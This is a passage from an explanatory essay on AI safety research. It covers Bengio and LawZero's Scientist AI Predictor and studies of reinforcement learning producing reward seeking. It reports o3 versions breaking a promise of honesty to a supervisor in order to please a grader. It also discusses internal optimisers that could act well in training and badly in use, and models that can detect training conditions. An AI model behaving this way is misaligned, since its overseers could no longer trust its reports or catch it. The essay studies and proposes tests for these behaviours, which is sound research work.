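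The designers also expect explanations to make a false answer harder to maintain. In the heater example, a 0.3 probability of a faulty thermostat batch led to a 0.62 probability that the heater was safe. To report 0.75 with the same explanation, the Predictor could lower the probability of the faulty batch to about 0.08. But that figure would be inconsistent with its answers about recalls and complaints about that batch, and the training objective penalises such inconsistencies.

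Bengio and colleagues concede that this doesn't fully solve the problem. A network could hold information in a form that no sentence expresses, and an internal optimiser could give coherent explanations while distorting the few answers that matter for safety. They reply that the distortions would have to be coordinated, which the bound makes improbable. This reply is therefore subject to the same uncertainty about C_bad. When a listener asked Bengio which part of the programme might prove hardest, he named a related worry, that the meanings of the statements inside the system might drift away from their ordinary ones.

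### Evidence from reinforcement learning

Højmark and colleagues studied whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to seek the approval of its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. When the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that seeks the grader's approval behaves the same as one that does what the developers want. The researchers therefore changed what the model believed about the grader. They trained two copies of the model on separate sets of invented documents, which implied opposite things about the grader's preferences. If the copies then behaved differently, the model's choices depended on its beliefs about the grader.

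They applied this to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised its supervisor it would be honest and could complete the work only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, documents implying the grader rewards completing the task | Broke the promise, documents implying the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
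|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Højmark and colleagues have some evidence that the later version wasn't simply better at absorbing documents. In 14 coding evaluations, they used documents that described harmless preferences about programming style. The model increasingly sided with the grader over users and developers as training went on, but its behaviour changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two other parties. The method still assumes that the documents changed the model's beliefs about the grader and not much else. It also can't show whether the model wanted approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

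The effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports a course project that tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The two training runs differ in many ways, so we can't tell from this result which difference matters.

*Physics of RL* suggests one way training could give a predictor a stake in its answers. In its mathematical toy model, reasoning about reward is more likely to take over when the training tasks are more diverse, presumably because it helps on all of them, unlike a habit suited to a single task. Even if such reasoning is very rare at the start, enough diversity lets it dominate. The diversity needed plots against the starting probability as roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales, so each tenfold drop in that probability multiplies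 the diversity needed by about the same factor. If real training behaves like this, the initial rarity of reasoning about reward gives limited protection wherever a general strategy earns more reward.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces "trait selection decomposition", a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They tested it on several reinforcement learning set-ups. Similar measurements of a predictor in training could replace some of the guesswork about C_bad.

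### From reinforcement learning to pure prediction

In reinforcement learning, the model's own outputs determine what the grader sees, so the model can score well by producing whatever the grader rewards. On a fixed dataset, the grade depends on how well an answer matches an existing record, and influencing people never improves that match. The results for o3 are therefore weak evidence that a Predictor trained in LawZero's way would come to prefer some outcomes in the world.

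They are better evidence for a less obvious failure. The Predictor does best on a fixed dataset by working out what the record contains, which is usually, but not always, the truth. Suppose a laboratory's thermometers all read five degrees high. The Predictor gets its lowest loss on the laboratory's records by predicting the readings. If someone then asks for the heater's actual temperature, which no record contains, a Predictor that had learned only to match records would give an answer five degrees too high. It would have no wish to overheat anything, but its users would be relying on the answer to a slightly different question from the one they asked.

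An internal optimiser that behaved well in training and badly in use would also need some way to tell the two apart. Bengio and colleagues mention a possible sign that a model could do this. In an experiment by several LawZero researchers, existing language models recognised both noise added to their activations and dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network. The Predictor keeps no memory between questions, which makes a long deception harder, but a network's weights can encode a fixed habit without any memory.

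The July 2026 paper contains no training runs, so the evidence about Scientist AI is still indirect. The method used on o3 could be adapted to test a Predictor. Engineers could make two copies, giving one records that imply regulators will close any bank forecast to have more than a 10 per cent chance of failing, and the other records that imply regulators will ignore the forecast. They would then ask both copies how likely the bank was to fail if the system released a 5 per cent forecast, which is too low to trigger a closure in either case. The two estimates should agree, provided the added records imply nothing else about the bank. If they differed, the engineers would have reason to suspect that the Predictor was choosing its answers to influence what regulators do.
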